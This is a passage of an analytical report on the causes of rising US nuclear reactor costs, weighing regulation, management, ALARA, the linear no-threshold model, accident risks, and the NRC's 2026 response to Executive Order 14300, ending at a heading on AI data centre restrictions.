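Pielke also cites Eash-Gates and colleagues as evidence that mid-construction rule changes drove up costs, because they found that indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They used a Department of Energy database that gives the cost of a typical plant with the same Westinghouse reactor in different years. They split the cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or site supervision, and calculated each account's share of the total increase. The largest indirect increases were in off-site engineering, supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

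The 72% figure is the share of the cost increase that was indirect, and it doesn't show what caused the increase. A regulator can raise indirect costs by requiring another inspection, but so can a manager who orders pipes late and has to pay supervisors for another month. Regulation can also raise direct costs, which make up the other 28%, for example by requiring thicker concrete. The 72% figure is therefore consistent with both large and small effects of regulation. Suppose a plant's cost rises by $1,000 per kilowatt, of which $720 is indirect. If regulation caused 90% of the indirect increase and half of the direct increase, it caused 79% of the total. If it caused 30% of each, it caused 30% of the total.

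In 1988 the database's compiler blamed the rise in costs on the growing number of safety rules, the reactions of owners and designers to those rules, and rework caused by constantly changing designs. It also mentioned inflexible quality assurance, managers' preoccupation with inspections and low morale among workers. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same source as blaming most of the increase on "accountability type requirements", such as regulatory reviews, inspection and testing. This supports the view that regulation mattered a great deal, and it comes from people who knew the accounts well. But the compiler, United Engineers & Constructors, was an engineering company, and any large project needs some of the items on its list, such as design review and project control.

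Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the causes of rising costs in one structure, the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They estimated that roughly 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and related on-site supervision interfering with the work. This is the closest published figure to a measured share for regulation, but it can't be applied to the whole plant because the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of the total. It also depends on judgement, since the researchers used patents, journal articles and engineering knowledge to decide what had slowed the work.

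Most of the increase in the containment's cost came after 1987, when Westinghouse redesigned it for a new reactor, the AP1000. In an emergency, air can cool the new containment naturally, so operators have less need to intervene. The steel shell now had to support itself and was five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted this change as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. Counting it as a cost of regulation would raise the share of the increase attributed to regulation.

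Slower work was the main problem before 1987. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity fell across American construction, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction, so the general trend explains only a small part of the decline. The steepest fall came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that the regulator's response contributed. Yet interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor coordination on site. Regulation therefore raised costs partly by slowing work, but some of the slowdown had other causes.

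### Different costs under the same rules

Costs varied widely among plants built under the same federal rules, not only between McGuire 2 and Shoreham, which differed more than fivefold. Forsyth and colleagues compare two model plants from the same database, both with a capacity of 1,144 megawatts and both entering service in 1987. The plant representing the best-run projects of the time had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build. The plant representing the median project took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion, or 74% more.

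Forsyth and colleagues then modelled who had caused the difference, which comes to $1.31 billion with interest at 4%. They assigned 40.6% to designers and managers, 26.1% to construction contractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers. They assumed the regulator was to blame for all the rework that resulted from unfinished designs. But Koomey and Hultman report that companies began building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. The companies chose to start that early, so 22.2% is probably too high for the regulator's share.

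But 22.2% could also be far too low an estimate of regulation's share of the historical increase. Both model plants had to comply with the rules of the 1980s, so the comparison omits whatever those rules added to the cost of even the best-run project. The other shares are uncertain too. When Forsyth and colleagues assumed slightly less competent contractors, the contractors' share rose from 26.1% to 38.2%. They built the model, which they call a stylised exercise, to help owners write better contracts.

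In the model, owners pay for overruns but don't cause them. Older statistics reviewed by Forsyth and colleagues suggest that the owner mattered a lot. The Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, examined 67 reactors and found that overnight costs were 35% lower where the utility managed construction itself, though the utilities that did so may have been the most capable ones. Komanoff, with a smaller sample, found higher costs at the six plants that utilities had both designed and built. He also found that experience helped, with costs falling by 7% each time the firm that designed the plant doubled the number it had built. At that rate, a firm's eighth plant would cost about 20% less than its first, which is a useful saving but small compared with a tenfold increase.

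Another popular explanation is variety in reactor designs, which Eash-Gates and colleagues tested on 107 American reactors. Across the industry, costs slightly more than doubled with each doubling of installed capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a reactor design was not enough to make it cheaper, but plants with the same reactor could still differ in the buildings, pipes and turbines around it. Another study that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite found that standardisation reduced costs in the United States and France.

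### Nordhaus's case against regulation

Ted Nordhaus has since gone further than the study he co-wrote, arguing in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that American costs rose in two steps, each after a major revision of the rules. Reactors completed after the AEC revised its rules in response to Calvert Cliffs took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. Those completed after Three Mile Island cost about three times as much as those completed in the previous eight years. He doubts that a lack of standard designs can explain this, because Westinghouse and General Electric supplied most American reactors and kept refining two basic designs. Costs also rose in Britain and France, which did use standard designs.

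Nordhaus's most persuasive argument is that most of the cost of regulation is in the reactor's concrete and steel, rather than in the paperwork and hearings people tend to associate with it. The latest French design, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. If safety rules are the reason for such designs, some of the cost that other researchers attribute to complexity or to research and development is a cost of regulation.

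The timing of the two steps is weaker evidence than he suggests, because each coincided with slower growth in demand and higher inflation as well as new rules. The first oil shock came two years after Calvert Cliffs, and the second came in the same year as Three Mile Island, when interest rates were also rising towards their peak. Adjusting for inflation removes the general rise in prices, but not the cost of keeping a site open for longer because the utility had run short of money or customers.

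Nordhaus accepts that other causes contributed, including labour and material costs, the lack of standardisation, and price regulation that let utilities pass on their costs and so gave them little reason to control them. He concludes that regulation played "a very significant role". The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports his title.

Even perfect data would not give a single correct figure for regulation's share of the cost increase, because the causes multiply one another. If new rules doubled a plant's overnight cost from $1 billion to $2 billion, while higher interest rates raised the cost of financing from 30% to 90% of the overnight cost, the total would rise by $2.5 billion, from $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion. At the old interest rates, the new rules would have added $1.3 billion, or 52% of that increase. But repealing them while interest rates stayed high would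 save $1.9 billion, or 76%. The logarithmic formula that Eash-Gates and colleagues use for such cases in their study of the containment would give 65%. All three percentages are arithmetically correct, so advocates can choose whichever suits their argument.

### Costs in other countries

Other countries built similar reactors under different regulators. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, while in China they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. The table combines these estimates with Pielke's figures, which are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt. Years refer to the start of construction unless otherwise noted.

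| Country | Overnight cost | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s; up to $11,000 for plants completed after 1979 | 40–60 months for plants completed in the 1960s; often 150–200 by the late 1970s |
| France | At least doubled | 65–90 months for the first large series |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 in the 1970s; $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s | About 48 months on average |
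| South Korea | $3,500 in 1972; $1,690 in 1997; up to $2,061 by 2013 | 50–58 months, then 72–79 for the newest |
| China | Halved, then roughly level | 60–72 months |

The comparison shows that reactors don't have to become ten times more expensive as a country builds more of them, but it doesn't show that costs normally fall. Koomey and colleagues point out that in the 2016 data, South Korea was the only country where costs declined in the modern era. The Cato Institute notes that costs also rose a lot in Canada and West Germany, though less than in the United States.

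France is the most useful comparison, because its state utility started from an American design and had no accident like Three Mile Island. French costs doubled, rising modestly within each series of identical reactors and jumping when the utility moved to a larger, more complex one. If American costs would have doubled anyway, a fivefold increase remains that is specific to the United States. The NRC and the courts contributed to that increase, but so did having dozens of separate utilities, private finance and a surplus of power plants. And if Nordhaus is right about complex designs, safety requirements explain some of the French increase too.

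South Korea's record looks like the best evidence that reactor costs can fall. The country began with an imported reactor, then settled on one standard design in the 1980s and built it repeatedly under a single utility. But the cost data come from that utility, and Koomey and colleagues object that nobody has audited them independently. Part of the decline also reflects the high price of the first imported plants. A 2012 scandal over the certification of parts delayed several reactors, which helps explain the longer construction times at the end of the series.

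Liu and colleagues attribute China's success to stable regulation, but also to domestic suppliers, cheap state loans, guaranteed electricity prices and good construction management. Some Chinese components, such as pumps and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. Liu is more cautious in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025). He writes that costs fell as the share of domestic content rose, but that he can't tell from the available data whether wages, larger production runs, financing or hidden subsidies were responsible. The savings came mostly from the first few units of a design, and China's recent move to more advanced reactors has pushed costs up again.

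Those costs are still low by American standards. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved ten reactors at an expected total cost of $27 billion, according to Energy Connects' *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* (2025). That is $2.7 billion each, less than a sixth of the cost of each new reactor at Vogtle in Georgia, though a forecast in one currency is not strictly comparable with a final cost in another.

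### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle are AP1000s, a model China has built faster and more cheaply, so the safety features in the basic design can't explain all of Vogtle's cost. The owners expected to pay $14 billion. The final cost was about $35 billion for 2,228 megawatts, or $15,700 per kilowatt. Without interest, it was about $10,800 per kilowatt. The reactors were finished in 2023 and 2024, seven years late.

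Most of the causes investigators have identified concern the companies that built Vogtle. A 2024 Department of Energy report, which Pielke summarises, cites poor engineering preparation, late and incomplete deliveries of prefabricated sections, inexperienced workers, and rework on components that failed their tests 40 to 80% of the time. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, installed steel three to four times more slowly than estimated in industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. V.C. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

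Regulation made some of these mistakes more expensive. Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Eash-Gates study, says in the MIT Climate Portal's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026) that the companies rushed to start before finishing the detailed design, partly because government incentives were about to expire. They then had to change the design during construction, and work stopped while regulators reviewed each change. Finishing the design first would have reduced the number of changes, and a more flexible regulator would have made each one less expensive. Forsyth and colleagues also mention an $800 million dispute between Vogtle's owners and contractors over delays in obtaining regulatory approvals. Regulation may also have raised costs indirectly, if it helped cause the 30-year gap in construction that left the industry without experienced workers.

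Large projects also go far over budget in industries that have no equivalent of the NRC. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, cites a study of 245 large dams that cost on average 96% more than planned, though the median overrun was only 27%. Rail projects went over by an average of 45% and roads by 20%. The usual explanations are optimism, poor planning, and deliberately low estimates from people who want the project approved. Vogtle's overrun was 150%, and American reactors begun after 1970 exceeded their estimated overnight costs by an average of 241%. Ordinary bad planning could account for a good part of those overruns, but reactors did much worse than dams, which are also huge, unique and slow to build. Plausible reasons for the difference include stricter and less stable rules, the greater complexity of reactors,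 and estimates that were even less realistic.

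## Were the nuclear safety rules worth what they cost?

Even if regulation caused most of the increase in reactor costs, the rules were excessive only if the last increase in their strictness cost society more than the harm it prevented. Reactors can harm people through the small doses of radiation that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation, and through large releases in rare accidents. That harm has to be weighed against the expense of the rules and the damage done by whatever fuel people burned instead. Most of these quantities are uncertain, and scientists still disagree about one as basic as the effect of a small dose.

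### The linear no-threshold model

Scientists usually measure a person's radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, and natural sources such as radon give the average American about 3 mSv a year. Among atomic bomb survivors, cancer deaths rose in proportion to the dose, but below about 100 mSv the extra deaths are too few to separate from ordinary variation. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so even the smallest dose carries a small risk.

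Under LNT, the expected number of cancer deaths is the number of people, times the dose each receives, times the risk per sievert. Suppose 10,000 people receive 10 mSv (0.01 sieverts) each, and the risk of a fatal cancer is 5% per sievert:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 deaths

The answer is the same if a million people receive 0.1 mSv each, the equivalent of one chest X-ray.

Nobody could confirm those five deaths by counting cancer deaths. In its 2026 proposal to change the radiation rules, the NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. About 2,000 of the 10,000 people would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 40 in either direction. To detect the increase, researchers would need to compare roughly 5 million exposed people with another 5 million who were the same in every other respect, including how much they smoked.

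Cells can repair damaged DNA, which is one reason to suspect that LNT overstates the risk of small doses. In 2015 three petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the model, arguing that low doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because no major scientific advisory body supported the idea as a basis for regulation. Some newer evidence favours LNT. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) found that among 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among those whose total exposure was below about 100 mSv. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. A threshold at that level would reduce the five deaths in the example to zero, so the dispute matters most when many people each receive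 very little radiation.

### Does ALARA set a limit on spending?

American rules limit the dose to 50 mSv a year for radiation workers and 1 mSv for the public. ALARA requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below these limits. This follows from LNT, because if every dose carries some risk, reducing a legal dose still does some good.

In *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop*, the engineer Jack Devanney (2020) blames ALARA for much of the industry's failure. On his blog, he says the rule sets no limit because regulators ask whether a company can afford to reduce a dose, not whether the reduction is worth the money. Any requirement that leaves nuclear power competitive therefore counts as reasonable. Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, popularised the argument in a summary of the book, concluding that nuclear power could never become cheaper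 than its rivals under ALARA because any saving would give the regulator room to demand more.

The word "reasonably" is supposed to prevent this, and American regulators have given it a dollar value. When they applied ALARA to reactors' routine releases in 1975, they asked for extra equipment only if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A rem is 10 mSv, so one person-rem could be one person receiving 10 mSv or ten people receiving 1 mSv each. The NRC's example of a reasonable limit is now $5,200 per person-rem, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). In the example above, 10,000 people receive one rem each, so it would be reasonable to spend up to $52 million to prevent the exposure. That is $10.4 million for each of the five expected deaths, close to what other federal agencies consider worth paying to prevent a death.

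Devanney is therefore wrong about the rule as written, but he has a better case about how people apply it. In 2021 the NRC was still explaining that ALARA does not require the lowest possible dose. It now says that the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that operators will use any available means to reduce a dose. It adds that what companies will spend varies widely and is generally well above its own figure. A company that spends $50,000 to avoid one person-rem is spending $100 million per expected death avoided, which is excessive even if LNT is correct.

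Extra protection can also cause harm. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker entering an area with slightly radioactive air might wear a respirator and full protective clothing. The gear slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could be more dangerous than the radiation.

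Still, ALARA can't explain most of the rise in reactor costs. It covers radiation doses below the legal limits, whereas builders added emergency cooling, earthquake supports and fire barriers to prevent accidents. In a draft analysis, the NRC estimates that its whole package of radiation changes, including the removal of ALARA, would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, or about 0.03% of the cost of the two new reactors at Vogtle. The estimate leaves out savings that the NRC could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more than existing plants. But the history also counts against Devanney's theory. If regulators had tightened the rules only as far as nuclear power could absorb and still compete, costs should have levelled off near the price of coal power. Instead, they kept rising after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

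### Accidents, coal smoke and deaths per unit of electricity

*What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2020) compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a large reactor produces nearly eight terawatt-hours a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
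| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Air pollution causes most of the deaths from fossil fuels. The nuclear death toll depends mainly on how many deaths are attributed to Chernobyl and Fukushima, since Three Mile Island adds almost none. About 2 million people lived near Three Mile Island and received an average extra dose of around 0.01 mSv, from which the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts about one death. A 20-year study of 32,000 residents found no consistent increase in cancer deaths. Wing and colleagues suspected that the doses had been higher than officials believed. Their 1997 paper, *A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant*, reported more lung cancer and leukaemia downwind.

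Chernobyl was far worse. The Soviet reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, exploded in April 1986. Two workers died that night, and radiation sickness killed 28 more workers and firefighters within months. By 2015, doctors had diagnosed roughly 19,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children, and the UN's scientific committee on radiation attributed about a quarter of them to the accident. Most patients survived. All larger estimates of the death toll rely on LNT or something close to it. The World Health Organization predicted up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis et al., 2006) predicted 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.

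At Fukushima in 2011, the radiation did much less harm than the evacuation. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. Local authorities have counted about 2,300 deaths from the stress and disruption of the evacuation, many among elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The UN committee expects no detectable increase in cancer. *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, 2012) used LNT to estimate 130 cancer deaths, with a range from 15 to 1,100.

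Ritchie counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Replacing the 433 with the 16,000 deaths estimated by Cardis and colleagues would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.19 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is six or seven times as high, but still a fifteenth of the figure for gas and less than a hundredth of the figure for coal. So nuclear power comes out much safer than coal even if we accept LNT. The coal figure is also based on the assumption that small amounts of pollution do proportionate harm, so anyone who drops this assumption for radiation ought to consider dropping it for smoke too.

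Deaths are only part of the harm from an accident. More than 150,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, and in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. Belarus has estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years. Together, the two estimates equal about 0.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity the world had produced by 2021. That is enough to pay for a good deal of prevention, though it would not make nuclear power a bad bargain.

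### Is nuclear power safe because of the rules?

Nuclear power's low death rate shows that it is safe now, but it may be safe because regulators were strict. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. The NRC later required plants to separate main and backup equipment, which was expensive but addressed a failure that had nearly caused a disaster.

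It would be equally wrong to credit every rule with the good record. The value of each additional rule depends on how dangerous the plants were before. Five reactor cores have melted down at large commercial plants, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of combined reactor operation. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. Suppose a serious accident costs $200 billion, and a set of rules reduces its probability from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 20,000 per year. The rules are then worth:

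$200 billion × (1/4,000 − 1/20,000) = $40 million per reactor per year

Over 40 years this comes to $1.6 billion, or $1,600 per kilowatt for a million-kilowatt reactor. A further reduction to 1 in 100,000 would be worth only $320 per kilowatt. Both are high estimates, because they count future damage as much as present damage and because a meltdown inside a sound containment building may harm few people, as at Three Mile Island.

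By this estimate, safety rules could justify some, but not most, of the increase in American costs, which reached about $10,000 per kilowatt for the most expensive plants. But if reactors without the rules would have had a serious accident every 1,000 years, reducing that to one every 20,000 years would be worth $7,600 per kilowatt. Nobody knows how often reactors built to 1965 standards would have failed, so nobody can say confidently that the rules as a whole were excessive. The case is stronger against particular requirements, such as tracking every pipe that was moved slightly or paying $100 million to prevent one expected death.

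### Japan's weak regulation

Japanese regulators, by contrast, demanded too little before the Fukushima accident. Tokyo Electric, the plant's owner, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for more research and postponed building defences. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators.

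Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under official guidance, operators didn't have to plan for a long loss of electricity, because they could expect to repair the lines or generators quickly. In 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

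A sea wall at Fukushima would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and waterproof rooms for the generators would have cost less. Even if the chance of such a tsunami was only 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected damage over the next 30 years was about 3% of $190 billion, or $5.7 billion, so a stricter rule would have been well worth its cost. Regulators can therefore be too strict about small doses of radiation and too lax about floods at the same time, and arguing for more or less regulation in general won't reveal either mistake.

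### How many lives did nuclear power save?

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity reactors produced by the death rate from the fossil fuels that would otherwise have generated it. They estimated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the same period. The death rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, so the number of deaths prevented could be much lower or higher.

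The estimate also depends on Kharecha and Hansen's assumption that, without the reactors, almost all of the electricity would have come from coal. At the death rates they used, the total would fall to about 1.1 million if gas had supplied half of that electricity, and to about 190,000 if gas had supplied all of it. Their forecast for the middle of this century ranges from 420,000 to 7.04 million deaths prevented, depending on the fuel.

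When nuclear plants have closed, the source of replacement power has varied from place to place. In 1985, a federal utility in the Tennessee Valley shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns. *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health* (Severnini, 2017) found that coal plants made up nearly all the lost electricity, pollution rose, and babies in the most affected areas weighed less at birth. When California's San Onofre plant closed in 2012, most of the replacement came from gas, according to *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (Davis and Hausman, 2016). Coal is the more plausible substitute for the American reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s and 1980s. But utilities cancelled many of those reactors because customers didn't need the power, and an unneeded plant displaces little coal unless its owner runs it in place of an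 existing coal plant.

Even the 1.84 million figure covers only the benefit of the reactors that utilities built. Estimating the loss from over-regulation also requires knowing how many more they would have built under better rules. That number can't be worked out from death rates, and weak demand and high interest rates would have kept it below the early forecasts.

### Shutdowns in Germany and Japan

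After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and scheduled the rest for closure. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to train a machine-learning model on how each plant responded to demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then used the model to predict how the plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An early version of the paper estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total social cost was $12 billion a year. The published version puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still far more than its estimates of the accident risk and waste that the closures avoided.

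This method is much better than assuming that coal replaced everything, because it tracks electricity hour by hour. Its main assumption is that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms without the phase-out. If closing reactors created political support for renewables, keeping the reactors open would have meant somewhat more coal than the model predicts, and closure cost less than estimated. But Germany had subsidised renewables heavily for a decade before Fukushima, and it could have used them to replace coal plants before reactors.

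Japan's nuclear shutdown did harm by raising electricity prices. The country stopped all its reactors and imported fossil fuels instead, which raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. People in places with larger increases used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Higher prices caused an estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national total would be about 4,600.

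The three economists argue that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. They compared their estimate with about 1,200 deaths from the evacuation. The official count later rose to 2,300, so their conclusion now depends on extending the result beyond the 21 cities. The prices also reflected the high cost of imported gas at the time. On the other hand, the study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

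Both countries closed reactors that companies had already paid for. Cancelling a reactor before construction loses its electricity too, but saves the billions of dollars needed to build it. The studies are therefore better evidence against closing working plants than against strict rules for new ones. And since the accident at Fukushima prompted the closures, part of their cost is due to the weak regulation that allowed the accident.

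### The effect of Chernobyl on new reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that construction of nuclear plants slowed sharply after Chernobyl in democracies but not in autocracies. They linked the decline in the United States and Britain to political pressure from fossil-fuel interests. They estimated that the pollution resulting from plants not being built shortened lives by a total of 318 million years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

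These numbers are probably far too high. The study estimates that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life. At coal's rate of 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a large reactor that replaced coal for 40 years would prevent about 7,800 deaths. If each of those people lived another ten years, the reactor would save 78,000 years of life, about a tenth of the study's figure. A plant with two such reactors would save about a fifth.

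The American total also implies that Chernobyl prevented more than 170 nuclear plants, although American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. Projecting the earlier growth in completed plants beyond 1986 therefore blames Chernobyl for a decline that had already begun. The comparison between democracies and autocracies is more convincing evidence that public fear can stop construction, but fear may work through elections and finance as well as safety rules.

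### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale as part of a plan to expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order said that LNT and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis, and told the NRC to reconsider both and consider fixed limits instead. Under fixed limits, a company would have to keep radiation doses below a set level, but would have no duty to reduce them further.

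In its July 2026 response, the NRC rejected the order's view of the science. It kept the linear model as "the most appropriate model" because it found no consensus on a safe threshold and no tested alternative. It also kept the dose limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, though it would allow higher limits case by case. But it would remove ALARA and require specific precautions as doses rise. Zhang reports that companies would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv. Between those levels and the legal limit, a company could decline to add further protection by showing that it costs too much.

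Critics would have preferred the NRC to define "reasonably" more clearly. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that ALARA already allows for trade-offs and should be improved rather than removed. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered clarifying the word but decided this would not settle the disputes for long. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency is removing ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Existing plants could keep their present programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and they have a reason of their own to keep doses low, because work in radioactive areas is slow and expensive.

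Removing ALARA makes the legal limits more important, and the American limit for workers is higher than the average of 20 mSv a year that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends. The NRC has declined to adopt the international figure, partly because American workers' actual doses were already lower. Higley points out that ALARA was in force when those doses were recorded, and suggests that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA is removed.

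The proposal would also raise a separate standard for radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The standard applies to a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary, and the NRC expects real doses to be much smaller. If someone received the additional 0.15 mSv every year for 40 years, LNT implies that their risk of fatal cancer would rise by about 1 in 3,300. That is small next to the 20% risk everyone faces, but the NRC should still show what the public gains in return.

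The radiation rule is one of more than 20 that the NRC has proposed or finished in response to the order. The table shows the status of some of the main changes as of late 2026, along with one that Congress had required earlier.

| Change | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework for advanced reactors | Final, March 2026 | Adds a new licensing route, which a 2019 law required |
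| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 | Removes ALARA but keeps LNT and the main dose limits |
| Environmental review | Proposed, July 2026 | Narrows the NRC's reviews |
| Government test data | Final, October 2026 | Lets companies use results from Energy and War Department reactors |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Aims to finish most hearings in about a year |
| Independent safety committee | Final rule announced, November 2026 | Concentrates its reviews on new or important safety issues |

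Comments on the radiation rule closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Nieh told Murphy that he expected the whole overhaul to continue well into 2027 (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The administration wants the NRC to approve new reactors within 18 months.

Some of these changes could save money without reducing safety. Hearings used to start only after the NRC's staff had finished their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that they will now start as soon as the agency accepts an objection for hearing. The licensing standards stay the same. The rule on test data could also save money safely, because companies must still identify any difference in design or site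 that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Narrowing the independent safety committee's work may save time now wasted on familiar designs, but it is riskier because outside experts are most useful when they find a problem the staff had not considered important.

### The AI Now Institute's objections

Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, object that AI companies' demand for electricity is driving governments to abandon LNT and ALARA without tested replacements. The NRC has since kept LNT, which answers half of this objection. Its replacement for ALARA is new, but it keeps the dose limits and includes a cost test that regulators have used in some form since 1975.

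Guerra and Khlaaf's complaint about independence is more serious. They warn that political pressure will skew the weighing of costs and benefits, and the executive order did tell the NRC that the science was flawed before asking it to investigate. The NRC was still able to disagree, and it refused to abandon LNT. The Energy Department, by contrast, dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees without a public rulemaking. Guerra and Khlaaf also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will supply them, because the customer most eager for a quick start then has influence over the company responsible for safety.

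Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents, because small errors could have catastrophic effects and the models would need access to sensitive nuclear information. They think AI cannot speed up the process and still serve the purpose of licensing, which is to understand why a plant is safe. That judgement is too sweeping for a technology that is improving so fast, although engineers would still have to check the drafts and take responsibility for them.

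Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that if new reactors served only AI companies, the public would bear more radiation risk without a substantiated benefit. The benefit depends on what the company would have done without the reactor. Kharecha and Hansen's count of prevented deaths assumes that reactors replace coal, but a reactor that supplies an additional data centre may not replace any. It could still prevent pollution if the company would otherwise have burned gas. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that an accident caused by rushed approvals could destroy public trust in nuclear power. Germany decided to close reactors after an accident in Japan, which suggests that the loss of trust would spread to other countries.

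## What restrictions do AI data centres face, and why?

Towns and counties impose most of the restrictions on American data centres in late 2026, although New York and Texas have also paused some state approvals. Developers need to find a place that will let them build at all, which is a simpler problem than the one reactor builders faced. Reactor builders struggled mainly with rules about how to build, which kept changing during construction.

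### Refusals and local moratoria

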